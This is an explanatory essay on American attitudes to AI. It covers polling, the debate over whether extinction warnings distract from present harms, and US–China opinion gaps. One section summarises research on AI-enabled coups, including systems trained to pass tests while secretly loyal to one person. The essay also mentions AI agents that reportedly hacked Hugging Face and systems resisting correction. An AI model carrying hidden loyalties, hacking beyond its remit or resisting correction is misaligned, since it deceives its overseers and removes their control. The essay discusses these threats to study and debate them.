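Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, in which 71% agreed with the headline and 2% thought the companies had too little power. The poll's sponsor, the Little Tech Association, represents smaller technology companies that want curbs on their larger competitors, but sponsorship is unlikely to explain a 69-point gap. In the same poll, 72% had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those described a positive experience. So at least 43% of adults think big technology companies are too powerful and have recently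 used AI. This supports Sun's point that AI's usefulness doesn't settle the political argument. But it also means that people can distrust the companies and still like AI. The poll also asked about technology companies in general.

So the polls support a modest version of the claim that people fear concentrated power. Most Americans in both parties hold the belief and readily say so. The polls don't show how much it matters to them compared with job losses, which the CBS respondents attributed to the companies exactly as often.

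### Is distrust the hidden cause?

Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* raises the question of how much opposition to AI comes from "anti-oligarchic sentiment", dislike of a world in which a very few rich people make the big decisions. The timing partly supports this explanation. By Krugman's account, goodwill towards technology companies had disappeared by 2022, before most Americans became wary of AI. In Pew's surveys, a majority became more concerned than excited about AI only in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Distrust of the companies may have prepared people to dislike AI, but it did not make a majority wary before ChatGPT was released.

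Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) test this more directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed pairs of invented policy proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. They varied the proposals' features and measured how much each one changed people's choices. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation beat one that did the reverse by about 12 percentage points. Whether the government or the companies would do the regulating made a difference of only about three points, and people had no clear preference in the part about AI at work.

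In the same survey, people who thought AI was risky were more likely to want regulation, while trust in technology companies made no significant difference. Well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals also preferred government to company control more strongly than everyone else did. A popular revolt against corporate power should show the opposite pattern. The experiment gave populists a poor choice, since someone who thinks the same elite runs both the government and the companies has little reason to prefer either. Wanting regulation is also not the same as being hostile to AI. Even so, the results fit public worry about danger better than public resentment of the industry.

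In August 2026 the pollster Public First surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, about building data centres for different purposes. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that a majority supported data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support was lower for training AI models. Banks and streaming services are large corporations too, so resentment of big business can't explain the difference on its own. People may resent AI companies in particular, or they may find online banking more useful than another AI model.

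Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports that, among 6,872 registered voters, opinions of data centres were closely related to opinions of AI, and that opponents increasingly distrusted AI and the big technology companies. This complicates Annenberg's finding that frequent AI users opposed local data centres almost as often as non-users, though people can use AI without approving of it. Although the article's title implies that scepticism comes first, someone who starts by objecting to a noisy building site nearby could easily end up with a low opinion of AI and of Amazon.

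People's views of AI can also shape their political views. Andreas Raff, Christoph Fuchs and their colleagues studied the effects of seeing AI as a replacement for human labour, and the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports the result. Someone who distrusts the whole system and hates AI may therefore have started with a fear about jobs. Surveys that only find the two attitudes together can't show that distrust of elites causes the hostility to AI.

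### Do people simply expect to lose out?

Brian Merchant criticizes concentrated power himself, but he doubts that many people hold the worldview Sun describes. In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026), quoted at length in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he suggests that people see AI as "an extension of an already inequitable system" and are not working out a theory about a billionaire plot. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, offers a simpler explanation. He told The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that disruption has winners and losers, and that after the last 20 years of technology, many Americans are not convinced they will be among the winners.

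Some evidence suggests that few people derive their opinion of AI from a worldview. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional survey data to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by their broader values, leaving out anything about AI, and then compared the share of each group that thought AI was good for humanity. The shares ranged only from 49% to 62%, and most of the disagreement was within groups. Views on redistribution separated AI's supporters from its critics in some groups but not in others. The paper cites the political scientist Philip Converse's old argument that ordinary people's opinions are much less consistent with one another than those of political elites. Someone who spends her time among activists and policy staff, as Sun did for a while in Washington, will meet people whose opinions are unusually consistent.

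Carl Benedikt Frey's theory that attitudes to technology follow income can explain opposition without reference to people's worldviews. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey distinguishes enabling technologies, which help people do their work or let them do something new, from replacing technologies, which take over work people already do. The telescope let astronomers see Jupiter's moons and put hardly anyone out of work, whereas the power loom replaced the weavers. By this reasoning, the same person may welcome an AI that helps with their job and oppose one that would replace them.

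Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about a sample from 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, 94–96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, but Americans accepted full automation in only about 30% of occupations. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of occupations, but the gap is in the direction Frey would expect.

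The second half of the survey is harder for Frey's theory to explain. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the share of occupations respondents were willing to automate rose to 58% when they imagined the superior AI. A cheaper and better machine is a greater threat to the workers it would replace, so support should have fallen if income were all that mattered. It probably rose because almost everyone was rating other people's jobs. A teacher who imagines an excellent automated cashier thinks like a customer. Frey's theory is about people whose own income is at stake, and it does not predict much solidarity from the rest.

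An Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 lets us compare fear for one's own job with a broader complaint about who benefits. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their family depends on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. Expecting to lose out therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain the pessimism of people with no such worry.

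In the same poll, 64% of adults thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 69% of that group were pessimistic about AI. Since 51% of all adults were pessimistic, this implies that only about a fifth of those who expected shared gains were pessimistic. The gap between the two groups is roughly 50 points, compared with 39 between the people most and least worried about jobs. Expectations about who will benefit therefore distinguish pessimists from optimists at least as well as fear for the family income does.

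This gives some support to the power critics, but the question is too broad to isolate their concern. Respondents who think AI is useless, or who are pessimistic about everything, would also say that gains for everyone are unlikely. Young adults don't fit the pattern either. Among those under 30, 45% thought everyone was likely to gain, compared with less than a third of people over 45, yet 60% of the under-30s were somewhat or very worried about jobs they or their families rely on. In these two YouGov polls, young people were less suspicious of the companies than their elders and less pessimistic about how the benefits would be shared, but more worried about their own prospects, so Persily's explanation fits them better than Sun's.

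The two explanations can overlap, because whether a worker loses out depends partly on her bargaining power. Sun gives the example of American factories in the twentieth century. Most had unions, so managers who wanted to bring in machines had to negotiate, and could offer safer work and wages that rose with productivity. Most office workers now have nobody to negotiate for them. A paralegal whose firm buys an AI system without asking her can resent her lack of power over the decision without having thought about oligarchs.

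### When concentrated power is the danger

Some power critics argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from what companies are doing now. Safety advocates can reply that concentrated power is one of the catastrophes they mean. They treat it as a risk specific enough that people can check whether it is growing and what would prevent it. One work from 2025 describes how it could happen quickly and on purpose, and another from the same year describes how it could happen slowly without anyone intending it.

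In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decrees and technicians to keep things running. Any of them can refuse, which has historically been an important protection. If AI systems could do this work, the dictator would have to persuade fewer people.

The simplest route to concentrated power is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An army of machines will fire on a crowd if ordered to, unless somebody has built it to refuse. Less visibly, a senior figure at an AI company could train a system to behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving him. Because AI systems help to build later ones, the secret loyalty could pass to their successors, which the armed forces might then buy.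 Or a small group could temporarily keep the most capable systems to itself and use enormous numbers of copies for strategy, hacking, weapons and propaganda. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone else to close.

In all of these cases the AI does exactly what someone wants, so making AI more obedient would not help and might make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems should refuse to assist in a coup, that military AI should follow the law rather than an individual, and that outsiders should inspect systems for secret loyalties. They also want several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them alone.

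*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without anyone plotting it. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI becomes better and cheaper in each of these roles, any company or government that keeps using people will fall behind its competitors, so each has a reason to replace people even if everybody dislikes the overall result.

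People lose leverage when companies and governments no longer depend on them. A strike is no threat to a company without workers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages has less reason to listen to citizens, as is already the case for some governments with oil money. These losses then make each other worse. Companies can use their wealth to shape the law, the law can favour further automation, and a culture made largely by machines can make the change seem normal. By the time people want to reverse it, they may no longer be able to, which would make it an existential risk even if no AI system had ever rebelled.

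People would still have votes and property, but it is unclear whether legal rights can last once the people who hold them are no longer economically necessary. Retired people do no paid work, and politicians are attentive to them, but they live in states that still depend on other people's work and taxes. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights in a state that doesn't. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are uncertain whether a loyalty planted in an AI system could survive determined inspection. Researchers can at least study that question now, by hiding a loyalty in a test system and asking others to find it.

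Critics of concentrated power have reached some of the same conclusions without any interest in superintelligence. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, found in 2022 that AI companies had used his writing as training data. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, he argues that AI could irreversibly corrode liberal democracy if it works exactly as intended, simply by amplifying the concentration of capital. He adds that this would happen even if AI made most people better off for a while. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same argument.

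People who worry that AI will concentrate power disagree partly about how capable it must be to do so. The AI Now Institute argues that even mediocre AI can strengthen employers and landlords at everybody else's expense. The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on machines being able to replace soldiers and officials. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can accept the first argument and reject the second, which is one reason these critics can find it hard to work together.

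Power critics usually worry about companies and billionaires, and many would give governments more control. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are as worried about presidents as about chief executives, so putting all of the most advanced AI under one government would not reassure them. In the slower scenario, even the owners may lose control, because those who insist on making their own decisions will fall behind those who let AI decide.

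That leads to a conflict over remedies. Breaking up the largest companies, or spreading advanced AI among many of them, would make it harder for any one group to seize power. But it would also increase the competition that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, displaces people. Redistribution has a similar difficulty. While it lasted, Chiang's Denmark would protect people from many of the harms he has in mind. But workers won the Danish welfare state partly because employers and governments needed them, and people who lived entirely on state payments would have little leverage if the payments stopped.

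## Does warning of catastrophe distract from corporate power and present harms?

Many power critics think warnings about catastrophe help the companies they want to restrain. They argue that people who are busy worrying about extinction have less time to worry about surveillance, layoffs or the gas turbines next to a new data centre. This distraction argument became prominent in 2023. On 30 May that year, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

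Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that an AI system would one day wipe out humanity. But they expected a malicious or reckless person using AI to do such damage much sooner, and they said AI was already causing harm that governments could address. They argued that if the signatories thought extinction was close, the executives among them should have been shutting down their data centres, and that if it was far off, more urgent problems should come first. The essay also objected to the executives' involvement, saying they wanted rules that would cement their own power, like people who profit from selling fire and also want to be trusted as the firefighters.

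The argument has taken many forms since, but most of them come down to this:

1. Warnings about a future catastrophe take up public attention, money and lawmakers' time.
2. Without the warnings, more of these would go to harms that AI is doing now.
3. The present harms deserve them more.
4. Therefore the warnings distract people from something more important.

Researchers can test whether warnings of catastrophe take attention away from present harms, but whether those harms deserve it more is a judgment about the size of the risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, leave that judgment out of their reconstruction of the argument and find even the factual part largely unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.) But calling the warnings a distraction implies that present harms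 deserve the attention more, and if the risk of catastrophe is large enough, they don't.

### "AI" as a single thing

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) have since developed the argument in much more detail in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They also extend it to protesters, who they think unintentionally help the companies.

They begin with the word "AI", which can refer to a computing method, a particular model, an app, a network of data centres or a superhuman machine that nobody has built. There are no agreed criteria for what counts as AI, and the things people call AI may not share any essential feature. Yet people talk about AI as if it were one thing and switch between meanings without noticing.

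Their best example is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said in a 2026 interview that the world would soon use a lot more fossil fuel, but should "lean into AI" if it wanted a sustainable future. The programs that help with climate modelling and new materials are mostly small predictive ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, drive the building of data centres. They need far more energy and have done little for the climate. Huang can use the achievements of the small programs to defend the large ones only because people call both AI.

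Luccioni and LaCroix also go too far in claiming that if "AI" isn't a unified class of technologies, laws meant to govern it will necessarily fail. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and gene therapy, and governments regulate it by writing specific rules under the general heading. They themselves report that the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic responded by adding watermarks.

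The criticism also applies better to slogans than to safety advocates' main proposals. The pause proposed in the pause letter covered only the most powerful models and would not have affected hiring software or cancer screening.

### A moral panic with the accusers inside

The paper then borrows an idea from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the British outcry over the mods and the rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s. In Cohen's model of a moral panic, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, and experts offer diagnoses. The authorities respond with new laws or closer surveillance, which often outlast the panic. The accused, usually a marginalised group, become what Cohen called folk devils, and anger at them draws attention away from the deeper problems that made people anxious.

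Luccioni and LaCroix see the same pattern in the alarm about AI, with two differences. The people raising the alarm are mainly the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build AI, whereas Cohen's accusers did not belong to the group they condemned. And the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of a commercial product instead of a group of people.

Executives warn of catastrophe, but so do many other people. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

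Moral panics are objectionable largely because powerful people turn the public against a weak group. The two differences also remove much of this objection. If the accusers are accusing their own products and no group of people becomes the scapegoat, the remaining claim is mostly that people are more alarmed than they should be. Luccioni and LaCroix include this in their definition, in which public outrage "far exceeds objective harms". Checking that requires an estimate of the harms, and they offer none for catastrophic risks. The research they cite on exaggerated fears of AI is about whether AI companions make people lonely.

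### Is alarm good advertising?

A company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also claiming that the product is powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore regard the alarm as sophisticated marketing. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a product's hype and adds to it.

Many writers took up the idea that such warnings serve as advertising in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and said this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be true and still be advertising, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to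 sell shares to the public. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour doesn't doubt Coxon's and Hubinger's sincerity either.

If the warnings are sincere, the claim must be that they increase sales and investment, and that effect is hard to find. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as talk of extinction became common. But Swoboda and colleagues explain both more simply, suggesting that ChatGPT attracted investors and also frightened people.

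The stock market provided a rough test that September. Within about a week, Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development because of the danger. On Monday 14 September, shares in Nvidia fell 3.3% and those of its rival AMD fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). If the warnings had worked as advertising, share prices would normally have risen. However, Nvidia and AMD sell chips and would lose business if the labs slowed down, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a slowdown rather than to the warnings of extinction.

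Luccioni and LaCroix add that fear of catastrophe can produce rules that protect the largest companies, such as licences, expensive compliance procedures and thresholds based on computing power. As they say, this depends on how governments design the rules. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on models trained with more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations, so the burden fell on the biggest developers. A licence with the same high fee for everyone would burden small developers most.

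The industry's largest super PAC made Alex Bores its top target in New York because he supported safety rules, which is not what we would expect if such rules generally protected the big companies. But the companies could still be fighting strict state laws while using warnings of catastrophe to argue for a national law that they can help write.

Luccioni and LaCroix's last claim is that protesters who denounce AI as a single thing with a will of its own repeat the companies' story about it, and direct their anger at a machine instead of the people who made the decisions. Some protests fit this description. Demonstrators have carried pictures of robots that look like the Terminator. But the paper gives no evidence that protests have made AI companies richer or more influential, and many opponents are against a particular data centre, not AI in general. Some activists also accept this criticism.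 Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay first published by the protest group Pull The Plug, begins by telling readers not to believe the criti-hype.

### What reading about extinction does to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

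One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

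Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look true by chance. The adjusted P-value corrects for this, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that value is below 0.05.

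| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
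| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, and the only significant one was an increase. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in how significant people thought the immediate harms would be, which only just missed the threshold. It is easy to see how this could happen, since a deepfake may seem trivial after five headlines about the end of humanity. But the third experiment was larger and found no such drop, and its figures are hard to square with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. (It wasn't an exact repeat, because participants in the second experiment rated one immediate harm each and those in the third rated several.)

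*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with safety advocates, concludes from these results that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes announced the paper just as flatly on social media. But in a University of Zurich press release, she said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

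The more cautious wording is right. The experiments measured what people thought straight after reading a few headlines, and a person can easily become more worried about two things at once. But a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so a hearing on one issue can displace a hearing on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention.

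### Money and lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence about institutions, drawn from an observational analysis of what happened after the warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

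The same analysis used a simple statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects on other topics were too small to distinguish from zero. One exception was copyright, which people tended to search for less when interest in existential risk was higher.

We can't tell from this evidence what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, so searches about present harms and grants for work on them could have risen even if concern about extinction diverted some attention and money. The grants also came within months of the warnings, and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities.

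Legislation is even harder to judge. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians still attend to present harms. But the legislature had already passed the vetoed bill, using time it could have spent on other issues. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to deal with the remaining risks.

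Experiments and search data also cannot establish whether executives talk about extinction to avoid questions about pollution or pay. That would take internal documents or testimony. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. If the executives hoped to change the subject, they failed. San Francisco passed a moratorium on data centres in October, and data centres were a leading issue in the November midterms.

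Some present harms may be neglected for reasons other than warnings of catastrophe. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it, suggests that companies mostly work on the risks that the law or their profits require them to work on. By the paper's own account, this is largely its authors' impression. If it is right, a company that stopped talking about extinction would not shift money to reducing addiction.

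### Which risks are the concrete ones?

Safety advocates' more basic objection is that the distraction argument assumes the catastrophic risk is small without showing that it is. If Hubinger's 10% is right, the expected death toll over the next decade is at least 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is about 8,000, and many ordinary dangers deserve more attention. How much attention the risk deserves therefore depends on its probability, which can't be estimated by counting headlines or grants.

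*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that we should care about both kinds of risk, and that critics ignore how people manage risk elsewhere. As the title suggests, the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to justify precautions. Conversely, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the likelihood of speculative threats may strengthen the case for working on present harms, or on poverty and climate change.

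Power critics answer that people who predict a catastrophe must provide the evidence for it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates observable risks, such as job displacement, bias and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that we should become more sceptical because nobody has seen a rapidly self-improving machine in the sixty years since researchers first imagined one.

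But for most of those sixty years, no computer came close to being able to do it, so the long wait is weaker evidence than it sounds. El Louadi's record also stops in November 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. His dividing line is also less clear than it looks, because under "current impact" for job displacement he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast. If that forecast can count as serious evidence, forecasts of something worse can't be dismissed merely because they are forecasts.

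Both sides accuse each other of ignoring concrete risks, but they mean different things by "concrete". For power critics, a risk is concrete if it is already hurting somebody and a journalist could document it. Lennard mentions data centres and AI weapons. Luccioni and LaCroix list strained electricity grids, depleted water, exploited workers, copied artwork and surveillance. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers environmental damage by AI companies the greater threat. For safety advocates, a risk is concrete if someone can describe how it would happen and check whether it is getting closer. Their examples are an engineered virus, a large cyberattack, a seizure of power and an AI system that people can no longer switch off. An empty reservoir meets both definitions, but a virus that nobody has released yet meets only the second.

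Many risks lie between these two lists. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to move from Google to Anthropic, ranked the risks by how capable AI would have to be to cause them. Large-scale phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) needed little more than the models of the time. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models, mass unemployment much better ones, and human extinction better ones still. He asked both groups to stop fighting each other and first persuade everyone else that there was something to worry about. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two lists more directly, arguing that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse.

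The two sides can also see different dangers in the same event. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Safety advocates can cite this as a small example of AI escaping control. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the technology, when ordinary law on negligence and product safety should apply. Both can be right, because a company can be liable for failing to control its system, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is liable for a bite.

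In other cases, people have to choose which problem to address. Someone worried mainly about discrimination may want companies to remove biased and abusive material from their training data, but that may do nothing to stop a misaligned system from resisting correction. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many to assign to each problem.

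## Why are Americans more hostile to AI than people in China?

Power critics and safety advocates disagree about which dangers of AI matter most, but in the United States both are talking to a public that already has doubts about AI. In China, most people tell pollsters that they like it. Commentators use this contrast to support theories about America's culture, economy and government, and they often quote the polling figures imprecisely.

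Most of the figures come from the polling firm Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries in March and April 2025 (Ipsos, 2025). Its published tables omit China, but the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes Chinese figures that Ipsos supplied separately.

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with several statements, including "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" and that such products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". Writers have quoted the answers to both statements, from different years.

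| Statement about AI products and services | Year of survey | Agreed in China | Agreed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make me excited | 2025 | 84% | 38% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 2024 | 83% | 39% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 2025 | Over 85% | 42% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 2026 | 85% | 38% |

The accounts seem to conflict because they report answers to different questions. FlowingData (2026) quotes 84% in China and 38% in the United States for excitement about AI. The magazine Asterisk gives "more than 85%" and "less than 45%" for a question about AI's benefits and drawbacks. The Chinese figure for 2024 comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The newest pair comes from Malay Mail (2026), which also reports 44% for Western Europe.

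Neither statement is about society, jobs or whether to slow AI down. A translator could be excited by a translation app and still dread what it will do to her income.

Comparing the United States only with China also makes Americans look more unusual than they are. In the next table, the first four columns of figures are from the 2025 Ipsos survey. The last is from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries surveyed in the first half of 2025. Pew used nationally representative samples and asked its usual question about concern and excitement. It did not survey China or Singapore.

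| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 64% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Canada | 31% | 64% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| Britain | 37% | 61% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Sweden | 34% | 55% | 43% | 46% | 31% |
| France | 40% | 50% | 41% | 42% | 35% |
| Germany | 45% | 46% | 49% | 49% | 29% |
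| Italy | 49% | 44% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 48% | 32% | 28% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 67% | 46% | 16% |
| Singapore | 67% | 58% | 73% | 81% | – |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% | 65% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 85% | 76% | 32% |

Canadians are as nervous as Americans and even less excited. The British are nearly as nervous, and Australians, at 67%, are the most nervous of all. People in continental Europe are mostly less nervous than Americans but not much more excited. Because Canadians share American attitudes, it is hard to explain those attitudes by something peculiar to the United States.

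### How big is the gap?

In the Ipsos survey, the share of people excited about AI was 42 percentage points higher in Indonesia than in the United States. But in Pew's survey, 14% of Indonesians and 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025, detailed tables). The two countries differ in Pew's survey mainly in how many people are worried.

Some of the discrepancy must come from the samples. Ipsos surveyed Indonesians online, while Pew interviewed them in person and so could include people without internet access. But South Korea is rich and thoroughly connected, and its figure also falls, from 69% excited in the Ipsos survey to 22% more excited than concerned in Pew's. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions. It is easy to agree that AI products are exciting, but Pew made people weigh excitement against concern, and 61% of South Koreans said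 they felt both equally.

If Chinese respondents answered the way Indonesians and South Koreans do, many of the 84% who are excited could be as worried as they are excited. Nobody can tell from these surveys, because Pew has no responses to its question from China.

An online sample is a bigger problem in China than in the United States. China has some 451 million rural residents, according to openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, and Stanford HAI warns, in discussing a different online survey of workers in 47 countries, that such polls can include too many young, urban and educated people in poorer countries. The researchers who ran that survey found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but such adjustments cannot show what people who are offline would have said.

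People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads out. This habit can inflate enthusiasm for AI, but it can't easily explain why enthusiasm far exceeds nervousness in one country and falls far below it in another. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesians were the most likely to say that they understood AI well (91%) and that companies should disclose their use of it (91%). The Japanese were the least likely to say either, at 41% and 66%. The real difference in understanding is unlikely to be that large. But a habit of agreeing should also make people say they are nervous, and only 43% of Indonesians did. Stanford HAI puts nervousness in China below 50% as well.

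Some people in China may not feel free to criticize AI in surveys, because the state promotes it as a national mission and cautious respondents might prefer to go along. But saying that you aren't excited by a shopping app is hardly dissent, so I expect fear of the authorities to distort these answers less than answers about the government. Censorship may matter more by limiting what people know, since someone who seldom reads about layoffs can be sincerely optimistic about jobs.

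The gap is also older than ChatGPT. Smith (2023), in *Why Americans fear the AI future*, cites a 2018 survey in which 65% of Chinese people and 23% of Americans were optimistic that AI would create jobs rather than destroy them. A large difference on another question, seven years earlier, is good evidence that the Chinese really are more positive, though the 46-point gap in excitement probably overstates how much more.

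### Have Americans lost their nerve?

One explanation is that American culture has turned against technology. *American Culture and the Decline of the Digital Spirit*, an essay from the think tank ITIF, dates the change to about 2011, the year Steve Jobs died, and blames the university-educated elite. It argues that fashionable people praised the internet before then for spreading information and making the economy grow, but have since competed to condemn it. The essay lists about fifty complaints that people make about AI, from biased policing to Alzheimer's disease.

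The essay models its warning on *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit*, by the historian Martin Wiener. England industrialised first and was enthusiastic about it for 40 or 50 years. Then, in Wiener's account, its elite came to value preserving the past above making and selling things. England was still the leading manufacturer in the 1880s, so the damage took decades to show. ITIF fears that the United States will follow the same path and that China and India could dominate advanced digital industries by 2075. It thinks the deeper cause is selfishness, which it calls a "culture of narcissism", after the social critic Christopher Lasch. In its view, earlier generations accepted the risks of cars and electricity for national progress, whereas people now ask only what AI will do to their own job or electricity bill.

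James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, makes a similar argument in his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*. He calls a society "Up Wing" if it will take some risks to get growth and new technology, which it expects to solve its problems, and "Down Wing" if it dwells on limits and dangers. He thinks the United States turned Down Wing in the early 1970s.

At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, cited the 2024 figures of 83% and 39%, according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026). He feared that a "fit of pessimism" would lead to 1,200 different state AI laws and let China win.

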